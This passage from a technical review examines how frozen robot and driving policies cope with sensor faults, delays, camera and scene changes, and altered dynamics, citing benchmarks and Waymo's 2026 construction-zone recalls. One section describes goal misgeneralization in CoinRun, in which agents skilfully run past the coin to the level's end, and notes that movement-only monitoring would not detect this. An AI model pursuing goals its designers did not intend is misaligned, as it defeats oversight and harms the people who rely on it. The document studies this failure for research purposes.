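Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) ran an earlier and broader set of tests in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*. They added common engineering problems to four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking with a two-legged, a four-legged and a humanoid body. In most of the tests the problem was present throughout training, so the scores show how well an agent can learn to cope with a fault. That is easier than meeting the fault for the first time with a frozen policy.

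Delays in observations and actions were among the most damaging problems. Performance fell quickly as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues delayed either one by up to 20 steps, and the two delays had similar effects. In both cases, the robot's current movement is based on a situation that has already passed. The agents tolerated delayed rewards much better, and on most tasks performance didn't drop significantly until the delay reached about 100 steps.

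Noise on the actions also did comparatively little harm, except to the humanoid. Performance fell both when sensors froze at their last value and when they dropped out, but dropouts did more harm at low fault rates.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues did test a policy that had finished training under normal conditions. They altered physical properties such as pole length, joint damping or ground friction. The effect depended heavily on which property they altered, and in many cases the policy failed completely. "A change in dynamics" is therefore too broad a category to rank as a single item.

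They also combined mild versions of the problems. Observations and actions arrived three steps late and rewards ten steps late, both readings and commands carried noise of 0.1, and sensors had a 1 per cent chance of freezing or dropping out for a step. The mix also included ten meaningless extra inputs and small variations in the robot's body. Alone, each problem had left performance close to its best. Together, they cost agents trained with the algorithm D4PG a large share of their return:

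| Task | Normal return | Return with all mild problems | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged walking | 999 | 788 | 21% |
| Cart and pole | 860 | 482 | 44% |
| Two-legged walking | 983 | 514 | 48% |
| Humanoid walking | 934 | 103 | 89% |

Testing one change at a time can underestimate the danger to a machine that has slight delays, noise and wear all at once. The robot's body also affects how well it copes. In a related test, where the agent had to repeat each action for several steps, the four-legged robot coped better than the cart and the two-legged walker, although it has more joints to control. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues attribute this to its natural stability. A robot that stays upright by itself has much more time to correct an error than a humanoid does.

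### What makes two changes equally strong?

All these rankings compare the size of a change in one channel with the size of a change in another. Wibowo and colleagues warn that changes with equal standard deviations may not be equally strong. For example, HalfCheetah's joint angles are in radians, so noise of 0.1 is an error of about 5.7 degrees. If the same sensors reported degrees, noise of 0.1 would be 57 times smaller and probably harmless. Action noise would then top the ranking, although the robot and its sensors would work just as well as before.

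Some studies measure different changes on scales that cannot be converted into one another. *CDRL* (2026) varies the size of observation noise from 0 to 10, but for actions it varies the probability of a disturbance from 0 to 0.30.

Changes are also hard to compare when experimenters choose the strength of each one by its effect on the agent. In tests on a simulated four-legged robot, *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026) uses observation noise of 0.01 and one immobilised joint, levels chosen so that the policy would not break down completely. This is sensible for testing a remedy, but if experimenters tune every change until the agent just survives, the scores cannot show which change is more dangerous.

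One way to compare noise levels fairly is to divide the noise by the amount the signal varies in ordinary operation. *SafeExplorer* (2026) describes a HalfCheetah agent with a backup policy for recovering from trouble, retrained at each level of action noise. Its return fell from 4,609 without noise to 2,813 at 0.10 and 1,863 at 0.20. Noise of 0.20 was about as large as the backup policy's own commands, but it would be a minor disturbance to a controller whose commands were ten times larger.

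In Gu and colleagues' experiment, commands run from −1 to 1, so their standard deviation cannot exceed 1, and action noise of 0.15 is at least 15 per cent of their normal variation. The observations are harder to summarise because they vary by different amounts. If a knee's angle normally varies by 0.4 radians and its speed by 8 radians per second, for example, noise of 0.10 is 25 per cent of the variation in angle but little more than 1 per cent of the variation in speed. Observation noise would probably still rank first, since at 0.10 it reduced return by nearly twice as much as action noise of 0.15, but its lead would be smaller than it appears from the raw numbers.

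A change can't be measured as a multiple of a property's normal variation if that property never varied in training. If the robot's mass was always the same, its normal variation is zero, and even one extra gram is an infinite multiple of that.

Another option is to scale the changes until each leaves the same amount of evidence in the log, then compare the harm. This tends to move action noise up the ranking, because it leaves less evidence than observation noise of the same size and so has to be made larger. Suppose a monitoring program predicts each joint reading from the previous reading and the logged command, with a typical error of 0.05. Observation noise of 0.10 enters the reading directly and raises the variance of the error from 0.0025 to 0.0125, a factor of 5, ignoring the noise in the previous reading. Action noise of 0.10 affects the reading only by moving the joint. If the joint's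 inertia reduces that movement to 0.02 within one step, the variance rises only to 0.0029, a factor of 1.16.

When the variance of a bell curve grows by a factor v, the KL divergence per reading is

D = ½(v − 1 − ln v)

This gives about 1.2 for the observation noise and 0.006 for the action noise. With one false alarm per 10,000 steps, an ideal detector using only these errors would need about 8 steps to detect the first and about 1,600 for the second. The action noise would have to be five times larger, at 0.50, to be as easy to detect. Gu and colleagues did not test that level, but 0.15 already reduced their runner's return by 47 per cent, so 0.50 might well reduce it by more than the 84 per cent lost to observation noise of 0.10.

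Measured in this unit, a harmful change that leaves no evidence in the log ranks first, and a repainted wall that doesn't affect the robot's behavior ranks last. The drawback is that the ranking depends on the log and the detector. A better motion sensor, for example, would make the action noise easier to detect and move it back down the ranking.

An operator may care most about the total loss over a year, which is the harm per episode multiplied by the number of affected episodes. In HalfCheetah, noise of 0.10 lowers the score by 4,850 points per episode when added to the observations and by 1,961 when added to the actions. Action noise therefore causes the greater total loss if it occurs more than about two and a half times as often. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues say most real systems have delays, so counting frequency also raises the rank of delays relative to a dramatic fault that a robot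 may never meet.

How often a fault acts within an episode also matters. In Gu and colleagues' tests on a simulated four-legged robot, noise that struck the observations every 50 steps lowered the return more than equally strong noise every 100 steps. Fault frequencies differ between fleets, so ranking faults by harm requires maintenance records as well as simulations. If those records show motor jitter three times as often as an equally strong sensor fault, operators of a HalfCheetah-like robot should repair the motors first, even though the sensor fault looks much worse in a single test.

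## Why do some sensor faults ruin a policy and others not?

Random errors in HalfCheetah's readings did far more damage than equally large errors in its commands, but sensors can fail in other ways. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) also lists drifting bias, time-correlated noise, delays and occasional dropouts among the errors in a walking robot's sensor data. Two of these faults can have the same average size but very different effects. The harm depends on how much an error changes the policy's actions and whether later readings allow the policy to correct them.

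### From a wrong reading to a wrong action

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give a bound on the harm. Suppose the true state is s and the sensor reports ŝ. The policy then draws its action from the distribution π(·|ŝ) instead of π(·|s). Let d be the largest total variation distance between these two distributions, over all states and all permitted sensor errors, and let R be the largest absolute reward for one step. Then

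lost return ≤ 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R × d

The size of the sensor error does not appear in the formula. Even a large error is harmless if it leaves the action unchanged, but a tiny error that changes "left" to "right" can do a lot of damage.

In one step, the false reading shifts at most a share d of the probability from better actions to worse ones, and the values of these actions differ by at most 2R/(1 − γ). Summing the losses over all steps, as in the simulation lemma, gives a total loss of at most 2Rd/(1 − γ)².

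The published bound on the loss from sensor errors uses a constant that is slightly too small. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and an agent earns 1 per step. A sensor error gives it a 0.1 per cent chance per step of taking an action that leads into a trap, where it loses 1 on that step and every later one. The true loss is 0.198, which exceeds the published bound of 0.182 but is within the corrected bound of 0.2. At γ = 0.99, the two constants differ by only 1 per cent.

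Both are then close to 20,000 × R, although the agent can never lose more than 200 × R. The bound is therefore informative only if d is below about 1 per cent. It doesn't help with a policy that always picks the same action for a given input, because even a slight change in that action makes d equal to 1. For a policy whose action is a single number drawn from a bell curve of fixed width, d is at most half the shift in the average action, measured in standard deviations.

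Sensor faults don't affect a policy that doesn't use its sensors, but such a policy usually performs badly. In a three-state example by Zhang and colleagues, swapped readings reduce the best policy's reward to zero but don't affect the reward of a policy that acts at random.

### One controller under several faults

A system with a single variable is enough to compare the faults. Let x be a machine's distance from its target, with the dynamics

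x(t+1) = 1.1 x(t) + u(t)

Without control, the distance x grows by 10 per cent per step, much as a leaning pole tips further. The policy sets the control input u to −0.7 times the sensor reading. If the reading is correct, x(t+1) = 1.1 x(t) − 0.7 x(t) = 0.4 x(t), so each step removes 60 per cent of the distance.

Suppose the sensor adds independent random noise with standard deviation σ. Each step keeps 40 per cent of the previous distance and adds 0.7 times the noise to x. Once the variance v of the jitter settles, it satisfies v = 0.16v + 0.49σ², so v = 0.58σ² and the standard deviation is 0.76σ. The machine jitters less than its sensor because successive errors partly cancel.

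A constant bias b never cancels out. The machine settles where x = 0.4x − 0.7b, or x = −1.17b. The sensor then reads −0.17b, so the machine appears to be almost on target when it is actually seven times as far away as the reading shows. If harm grows with the square of the distance, a bias of size σ does 2.3 times as much harm as random noise of size σ.

Noise correlated over time falls in between. With φ = 0.95, the value Nasvytis and colleagues use in their illustrations, the jitter is 1.14σ. This is nearly as bad as a constant bias, because each error lasts longer than the few steps the policy would otherwise need to recover.

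With a delay, every reading is correct but old. Suppose random pushes, such as gusts of wind, also act on the machine. With prompt readings, the variance of x is 1/(1 − 0.16) = 1.19 times that of the pushes. If each reading is one step old, the policy responds to x(t−1) and the variance rises to 3.37 times that of the pushes. With a delay of two steps, the rule without pushes becomes

x(t+1) = 1.1 x(t) − 0.7 x(t−2)

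If x is multiplied by z at each step, z must satisfy z³ − 1.1z² + 0.7 = 0. Two of the three solutions are complex numbers of magnitude 1.05, so the machine swings from side to side about once every ten steps, and the swing grows by about 5 per cent per step. The policy keeps pushing towards the target after the machine has crossed it.

A weaker response might seem safer, but it helps against only some of these faults:

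| Fault | Result with u = −0.7 × reading | Result with u = −0.2 × reading |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise, size σ | jitter of 0.76σ | jitter of 0.46σ |
| Correlated noise, φ = 0.95 | jitter of 1.14σ | jitter of 1.64σ |
| Constant bias b | offset of 1.17b | offset of 2b |
| No delay, random pushes | 1.19 times their variance | 5.26 times |
| One-step delay, random pushes | 3.37 times their variance | 6.52 times |
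| Two-step delay, no pushes | growing swings | swings die out |

The weaker response reduces the jitter from independent noise and prevents the growing swings. But it is barely strong enough to overcome the machine's tendency to drift away, so a lasting error carries the machine further before the policy stops it. Making a policy less sensitive to a reading limits the wrong actions that the reading can cause, but also limits the policy's ability to recover.

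The source of a delay matters less than its length. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) treats late observations, slow computation and late execution as equivalent, because only the total delay affects the decision. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues likewise found that delayed observations and delayed actions did similar damage. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) points out that the same delay is worse in a fast-changing system, because the state changes more before the policy can respond.

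### When readings go missing

The harm from a missing reading depends on what the software puts in its place. In the example, a zero means "on target", so the policy does nothing and the distance grows by 10 per cent. If zeros replace a random half of the readings, the variance in distance caused by outside pushes rises from 1.19 to 3.17 times the variance of the pushes themselves. If zeros replace 80 per cent of the readings, the variance in distance grows without limit.

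A sensor that freezes at its last value affects the machine differently from one that drops out and reports zero. Suppose the sensor fails just after a healthy step has moved the machine from 1 to 0.4. After one missing reading, the machine is at 0.44 if the sensor reports zero and at −0.26 if it still reports 1. After two, the positions are 0.48 and −0.99. Freezing is therefore less harmful for one step but more harmful from the second step on. This may help explain why Dulac-Arnold and colleagues found dropouts more harmful than frozen sensors when faults were rare.

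Some camera drivers send a blank frame, which is a false zero, when the real one is late. In *Median Temporal Ensembling* (2026), the success rate of a camera-guided robot arm's policy at moving a can fell from 100 to 51 per cent when two of every seven queries had blank frames.

Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, trained policies to control the shape of the hot gas in a tokamak, an experimental fusion reactor, using 114 magnetic sensors that can fail. They replaced missing readings with each sensor's average value and hid a random selection of sensors in each training episode. They then tested the policies in simulation without the sensors that were broken at the real reactor, about 29 per cent of the total. The average shape error was 5.4 centimetres after training with 10 per cent of sensors hidden and 4.1 centimetres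 after training with 30 per cent hidden. A policy trained on exactly the broken set reached 3.4 centimetres, so with 30 per cent hidden, not knowing in advance which sensors would fail added only 0.7 centimetres to the error.

Average results can hide a serious weakness in a policy. *Admissable* (2026) tested simulated walking robots with missing readings and judged each policy by its worst case. A policy that coped with many different losses could still fail badly when it lost one particular set of readings. Such tests are uncommon, and *MEMBOT* (2025) found that few studies had focused mainly on sensor dropout.

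### Averaging works against random noise

The average of n independent errors is smaller than a single error by a factor of √n. But an average also includes old readings, which introduces a delay. If the example policy responds to the average of its last two readings, the jitter rises slightly, from 0.76σ to 0.79σ.

A better filter also uses the known dynamics to predict the current position from its previous estimate and the last action. It then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new reading. In the example without outside pushes, the most accurate filter moves it 17 per cent of the way, which cuts the jitter to 0.47σ.

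*Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (2026) describes a filter of this kind for a policy that controls a simulated fluid flow. The filter gives each noisy reading a weight of one tenth and passes its estimate to the policy, which needs no retraining. Over eight test cases, the average cost was 74.9, compared with 71.9 for a controller trained with TD3. The difference was within the 10 per cent margin the researchers had set beforehand.

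The same filter makes a constant bias worse. In the example, it increases the offset from 1.17b to 2.2b because it processes a lasting error as if it were real position data.

Longer memory doesn't remove the ambiguity. If y = x + b is the biased reading, the record follows

y(t+1) = 1.1 y(t) + u(t) − 0.1b

A correct sensor on a machine under a steady push of −0.1b would produce the same record. The policy should steer the reading to b if the sensor is offset, but to zero if the machine is being pushed. To tell which is happening, the policy needs other information, such as a second sensor, a known landmark or the knowledge that no steady push exists.

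Pei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand*, tested random and constant errors on a policy with memory. In simulation, a robot hand fits a cap onto a bottle or a plunger into a syringe, using its joint angles and estimates of where the parts are. The researchers trained the policy with random position errors of 1 centimetre, and its performance stayed above 60 per cent on both tasks when the errors were 3 centimetres. With a large constant offset added, the syringe policy did worse than one that received no information about the parts' positions.

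### Learning to distrust a sensor

A policy can also learn in training to rely less on a noisy reading. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, studied this in simulated robot arms that learned by copying human demonstrations instead of from rewards. Malili added independent noise to the recorded position of the object. A person steers the arm towards the object, so the arm's own position also indicates where the object is, and the policies learned to combine the two sources. They give the reading a weight of

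α = V/(V + s²)

where s² is the variance of the sensor noise and V is the variance of the error in the guess based on the arm.

For a policy trained to pick up a can with 12 millimetres of noise in the reading of the can's position, α was 0.25, meaning that a change in the reading affected its actions a quarter as much as it affected those of a policy trained without noise. But Malili measured this with the arm in positions from the human demonstrations. When the policy drove the arm itself and the reading was wrong by a constant 10 millimetres, its aim shifted by about 85 per cent as much as that of the policy trained without noise. The arm's position no longer provided independent evidence of where the can was, because the policy had moved the arm there by following the false reading. Until the gripper touches the can, the policy cannot distinguish a constant offset from a can in a different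 place.

Of the 15 policies suitable for this comparison, none kept the protection seen in the first test, and eight followed the offset almost completely. Training with noise also reduced performance when the readings were perfect. For diffusion policies, one of the two types tested, the success rate at moving the can was 100 per cent without training noise and fell to 88, 65 and 22 per cent with 6, 12 and 24 millimetres of noise.

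Malili also gave some policies several successive readings at once, in a task where the arm fits a nut onto a peg. With four readings instead of one, the policies' sensitivity to the reported position rose from 19 to 49 per cent of its noise-free level under independent noise, but only from 27 to 41 per cent under correlated noise. Extra readings make the reported position more reliable, but they help less when their errors are similar.

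Learning to rely less on a faulty reading helps more when the task does not depend on that reading. A robot can dance or balance without knowing its exact position in the room, but it needs to know where a can is to pick it up. Shehata (2026), in *From Festival Video to the Stage*, trained a humanoid robot to perform a Japanese festival dance. When trained with ordinary random noise, the robot followed the slowly drifting estimate of its own position, and completed the dance only on a foam mat with people steadying it. After training that included drift, it danced unaided on a hard floor for 22 seconds before falling. The floor and other conditions differed between the tests, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. *HuB* (2025) describes a balancing humanoid that does not use the drifting position estimate.

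### Memory can undo part of a delay

If a policy remembers its recent actions, it can work out the present from an old reading. With a two-step delay, the example policy can compute

x(t) = 1.21 x(t−2) + 1.1 u(t−2) + u(t−1)

Without outside pushes this is exact, and the delay does no further harm. With pushes, the policy has no information about those that came after its last reading. Memory still prevents the growing swings, but the variance of x increases with the delay, from 3.95 times that of the pushes for a two-step delay to 35 times for a ten-step delay.

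*Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) reports the same pattern for BPQL, an algorithm designed for delays, in HalfCheetah and a simulated humanoid. When the environment had no randomness, performance dropped at first but fell little more as the delay grew. With 5 per cent noise on the actions, longer delays hurt performance noticeably more. These policies were trained under the same delay they later faced.

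*Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?* (López and Cruz, 2026) tested delays of up to 16 steps on eight simulated tasks and summarised performance over all delays in a score from 0 to 1. Giving the SAC algorithm a record of its recent actions raised its score from 0.18 to 0.81 on swinging up a pendulum, but left it at 0.02 on balancing a pole on a cart.

Results from the other six tasks suggest that a policy can use late information if it has time to recover from early mistakes, which it can't do once a fall has ended the episode. In four of the eight tasks, including the pole on a cart, the episode ends if the robot or pole falls, and the record of actions raised the score by less than 0.01. In the other four, it raised the score by between 0.04 and 0.63.

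Delays may also differ from those a frozen policy was trained with. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) trained agents on random delays of 0 to 20 steps, then tested them on delays of 10 to 20. Performance dropped sharply for an agent that received recent observations as one undivided block, while it remained stable for one that used each observation's age to update a learned model of the world.

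Memory can also prolong a fault. In *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Nodari and Cerutti (2023) trained agents that track their progress through a task by recording events such as "button pressed", then corrupted 30 per cent of the event reports. The success rate fell from 100 to 61 per cent in one small grid world and to 97 per cent in another. In the second world, the agent learns its goal from a symbol at the start. If the first report of that symbol is wrong, the agent stores the wrong goal and fails even if every later report is correct.

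## When does a new camera angle, scene or starting position matter?

A working camera can mislead a policy if someone remounts it at a slightly different angle. If a camera one metre from a table turns by 5 degrees, everything in its image shifts as though the table had moved about 9 centimetres, which is enough for a gripper to miss a can. A person steering the arm by the new image would have little trouble, because people judge the can's position relative to the table and the gripper. A policy may have learned to do the same, or it may have learned to make a certain arm movement whenever the can appears in a certain part of the image. In the second case, the turned camera acts like a position sensor with a constant bias.

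Training doesn't favour one rule over another if both earn the same reward. An image contains thousands of numbers, and many of them help predict the right action as long as the scene stays the same. A policy can rely on any of these numbers, including ones a person would consider irrelevant.

### Why a policy can rely on the wrong clue

Suppose the right action is to move the arm to a can at position x. The can stands on a tray, always at the same spot, so the tray's position also reveals x. The tray fills more of the image, and its signal is k times as strong as the can's. A simple policy adds the two signals with weights w₁ and w₂ and moves the arm to

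u = w₁x + w₂kx

This is correct in every training example if w₁ + kw₂ = 1, which infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, so if both weights start at zero, w₂ grows k times as fast as w₁. After training, the tray's share of the decision is k²/(1 + k²), or 90 per cent when k = 3. If someone then moves the can 10 centimetres along the tray, the arm moves only 1 centimetre further, even though the policy made no errors in training.

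If the can and the tray move independently in some of the training examples, only w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 fit them all, and enough training removes the dependence on the tray. Real networks are far more complicated than this sum, but experiments show that they also rely on incidental clues and benefit from varied training examples.

### Colours, cameras and roads

RL-ViGen, a benchmark that Yuan and colleagues published in 2023, tested how well policies that act on images cope with scenes they never met in training. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed its results by channel. They read each method's normal score off the published learning curves, averaging the last tenth of training, so the losses are approximate. These are the success rates for a simulated robot hand:

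| Training method | Normal | New colours, easy | New colours, hard | New camera view, easy | New camera view, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VRL3 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 61% | 22% |
| SGQN | 89% | 62% | 32% | 73% | 51% |
| PIE-G | 86% | 65% | 60% | 71% | 16% |
| CURL | 86% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 61% | 23% |
| SRM | 67% | 59% | 37% | 61% | 13% |
| SVEA | 51% | 42% | 23% | 42% | 10% |

VRL3 had the best normal score but failed completely when the colours of the background, objects and table changed. PIE-G did best with the hard colours but worse than VRL3 with the hard camera view. Normal scores did not predict these differences, since VRL3 and SGQN were almost equal before the change. "Easy" and "hard" are the benchmark's labels, and a hard colour change and a hard camera change may not be equally large, so the table is better for comparing methods than for ranking the two changes.

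The benchmark also included moving backgrounds and lights, which count as changes in dynamics. The policies responded to them much as they did to fixed new colours. PIE-G succeeded 66 per cent of the time in the easy version and 56 per cent in the hard one, while VRL3 never exceeded about 1 per cent. How the scene looked mattered more for these policies than whether the change was in the dynamics.

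Changes within a single channel can have very different effects. Wibowo and colleagues assign both weather and road layout to the starting state. In the driving simulator CARLA, SVEA scored about 90 on the highways where it had trained. It scored 98 in easy new weather and 22 in the hardest weather, but only 3.3 on roads with roundabouts, narrow lanes and tunnels. DrQ had the best score on these new roads, 16, though it had scored only 38 on the highways.

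Unlike new weather, the new roads also require new manoeuvres. The correct steering on a given highway is nearly the same at noon and at dusk, so a policy that recognises the road can keep driving as before. A highway policy has never practised the manoeuvres that a roundabout requires, so recognising the roundabout would not be enough.

When RL-ViGen replaced a Panda robot arm with two other models, changing both the arm's appearance and its movements, all seven training methods in that test lost between 75 and 84 per cent of their return. The test doesn't separate the effect of appearance from that of movement. With only a new background, DrQ-v2, CURL and DrQ lost even more, 87 to 90 per cent, while the other four methods lost 30 to 40 per cent.

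### Seven changes to a robot arm's task

Many newer robot policies are vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction such as "pick up the alphabet soup" and produce movements. They learn mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations rather than from rewards, but once their weights are frozen, they face the same changes as any other policy.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten such models on simulated tasks from LIBERO, an existing benchmark, and varied seven conditions one at a time. The first column of figures below averages the drop in success over all ten models, and the others give the success rates of three of them:

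| Change | Average drop, in percentage points | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 97% | 94% | 95% |
| Camera viewpoint | 62 | 60% | 16% | 4% |
| Robot's starting pose | 60 | 37% | 7% | 50% |
| Image noise and blur | 40 | 77% | 79% | 25% |
| Object layout | 30 | 77% | 70% | 34% |
| Lighting | 30 | 86% | 80% | 59% |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 82% | 61% | 72% |
| Background | 23 | 92% | 79% | 80% |

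Changes in camera viewpoint and starting pose did the most harm on average, though which of the two was worse varied by model. Four of the ten models are versions of OpenVLA, so the averages give that design extra weight.

The camera may rank at the top partly because Fei and colleagues moved it so far. They placed it up to twice as far away, or moved it around the scene by as much as 75 degrees, which shows a different side of every object. They describe their changes as modest, but that is true only of some, such as turning the camera by 2 degrees.

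A new starting pose can cause a policy to fail if the arm started from nearly the same pose in every demonstration. The policy can succeed from that pose by reproducing nearly the same movement each time, but from another pose the movement ends in the wrong place. Fei and colleagues conclude that some of the models do rely on memorised movements instead of using the camera images to correct their movements.

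A second camera, mounted on the robot's wrist, made some of the changes less harmful. When the main camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 60 per cent of the time with a wrist camera and 17 per cent without one. Three models still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of trials with the main camera blacked out, but almost never with both cameras blacked out. With a new starting pose, however, the version without a wrist camera did slightly better, succeeding 44 per cent of the time compared with 37 per cent for the version with one. This may be because a new pose also changes the wrist camera's first view.

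The layout tests either added unfamiliar objects to the scene or moved the target object. Adding objects did little harm to five of the models, including π0 and UniVLA. Moving the target did much more harm, even though the instruction still identified it correctly. We would expect this of policies that have learned where the target usually is, as in the example of the can and the tray.

The models tolerated reworded instructions partly because they ignored them. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks and much worse only on the group with the longest tasks. They then changed what the robot had to do, for example by asking for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, because the robot usually carried on with the original task. Ignoring the instruction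 hurts performance only when the instruction contains information the policy needs.

Fei and colleagues also tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials per pair, and the losses were consistently larger than they would be if the two effects were independent. For example, if one change leaves 80 per cent of the normal successes and another leaves 60 per cent, independent effects would leave 48 per cent when combined.

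More varied training helped with some changes much more than others. Further training on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes raised the success rate of a version of OpenVLA-OFT from 56 to 93 per cent under camera changes, but only from 22 to 30 per cent with new starting poses.

### How newer models compare

By October 2026, one model had largely overcome the problem with starting poses. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded in 96.2 per cent of the LIBERO-Plus tests with altered starting poses, 6.5 percentage points more than the best competitor. It succeeded in 98.2 per cent of tests on the original tasks and 87.8 per cent across all seven kinds of change. Changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of the scene remained a problem, which the researchers attribute to the need to reason about the scene as a whole.

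Other models' success rates still fall further. In *RoboSeed* (2026), the model ABot-M0 succeeded 96.75 per cent of the time on the original tasks and 80.03 per cent over the 10,030 altered ones, without extra training. Its success rate fell most on tasks that tested different goals and long sequences of actions, where it failed about a quarter of the time. Most scores from 2025 were far lower, but a rise in the failure rate from 3 to 20 per cent would still matter a great deal in a warehouse.

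The same training method can also fix different weaknesses in different networks. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) applied its method, JAM, to two pretrained networks, Ovis-U1 and Wan, and compared each with a baseline on the same 1,506 altered tasks. With Ovis-U1, JAM succeeded in 71 camera tests that the baseline failed, and failed in 9 where the baseline succeeded. With Wan, the numbers were 31 and 28, so JAM made almost no difference to the total number of camera tests passed. Wan gained most on altered starting poses, where the numbers were 45 and 10.

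### When the skill survives but the goal does not

A robot arm that neatly picks up the soup when asked for tomato sauce has kept its skill but applied it to the wrong object. The best-known demonstration of this kind of failure uses CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns a reward.

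Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then placed the coin at random in places the agents could reach, the agents still got past the obstacles but often missed the coin and ran on to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent under new conditions but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend.

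In the training levels, "go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" lead to the same place and earn the same 10 points. However long the agent trains on those levels, its reward can't distinguish the two rules, and neither can a test on more levels of the same kind. The coin and the wall correspond to the can and the tray. "Goal" only describes behaviour here, since an agent that keeps moving right would look much the same as one that seeks the wall.

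Unlike the VRL3 hand, which could no longer do its task at all, an agent that runs past the coin shows no sign of difficulty, so a program that monitored only its movements would find nothing unusual. The failure would be visible in a log that included rewards, because the expected 10 points would be missing. The camera images would also show the change, but it would be hard to notice because the coin is a small part of the picture and every level looks different.

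A little variety in training can prepare an agent for many new positions. Langosco and colleagues varied how often the coin appeared at a random place during training, and agents trained with more random placement missed the coin less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a version of the experiment in which the coin could be anywhere in the last fifth of each training level. The resulting agent also found coins anywhere in the first four fifths, where it had never seen one during training. The training didn't have to cover every position, because variation within the last fifth was enough to make "go to the end" a worse rule than "go to the coin".

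Designers can vary the coin's position only if they realise that it matters. *CoinRun* (2023) describes another approach, in which an agent called ACE keeps learning. ACE first trained with the coin always at the right, then on levels with the coin elsewhere, where it received no information about rewards. It learned to pursue the coin. Images from the new levels can show that the coin and the wall are separate things but not which one earns the reward, so an agent needs some further assumption to choose between them, and a frozen policy cannot use the new images at all.

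### Closed lanes on the freeway

Roadworks change a road's layout but not the car, its sensors or the road surface. In 2026 they caused repeated trouble for Waymo, which runs the largest fleet of driverless taxis in the United States. Waymo described the first incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed in July with NHTSA, the national road-safety regulator. In April, its cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps in Phoenix and entered planned construction zones on six occasions. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way.

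According to the filing, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The first would be a failure of perception, like that of a policy that no longer recognises an object in a new colour. The second is closer to CoinRun, because the car would be skilfully avoiding one danger but driving into a place where it should not be. The resemblance is only in the behaviour, since the filing does not explain how the software came to have those priorities.

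Waymo restricted freeway driving after the May incidents and updated the software on its cars between 16 and 29 June. The new version was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow down when the car might be in one. Freeway trips began again on 25 June.

The problem returned on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, as the Associated Press reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from all freeways in the state, and Waymo suspended its freeway trips elsewhere. Its cars continued to run on ordinary streets.

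The ban took effect on 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo must prove its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex road conditions before they may return to freeways. This requirement covers more than the particular closures where the cars had gone wrong, which makes sense because an earlier repair did not prevent a recurrence.

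Waymo then filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic. The recalls covered 4,488 cars, the whole driverless fleet, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The intersection recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A person would normally assume that the officer was still there and the instruction still applied. Waymo finished the update for this problem on 6 November but was still working on the one for closed lanes when it announced the recalls, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

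The changed layout at the freeway closures led to no collisions or injuries, and Waymo says that its cars cause far fewer injuries than comparable human drivers. The Department of Motor Vehicles based its decision on what could have happened, because workers and equipment were in the zones that the cars entered. This is a practical example of the difficulty with rare disasters, where an average over past trips is a poor measure of the danger.

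A software update may also have failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is investigating the update, which dates from late 2025. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed it.

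## What happens when actions have different effects or stop working?

A policy can read its surroundings correctly, choose the same command as in training and still get a different result. For example, a walking robot moves less for the same motor command if it is carrying a heavy box or if its motor is worn. The box changes the physics and the wear changes the actuator, but the distinction makes no difference to a frozen policy. In both cases, the command it learned has a different effect, and the policy can respond only to what it observes afterwards.

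### How much a simple controller can absorb

The machine from the discussion of sensor faults drifts 10 per cent further from its target at each step unless the policy pushes back with u = −0.7x. Suppose the sensor is now perfect, but the actuator delivers k times the push that the policy asks for:

x(t+1) = 1.1 x(t) + k u(t) = (1.1 − 0.7k) x(t)

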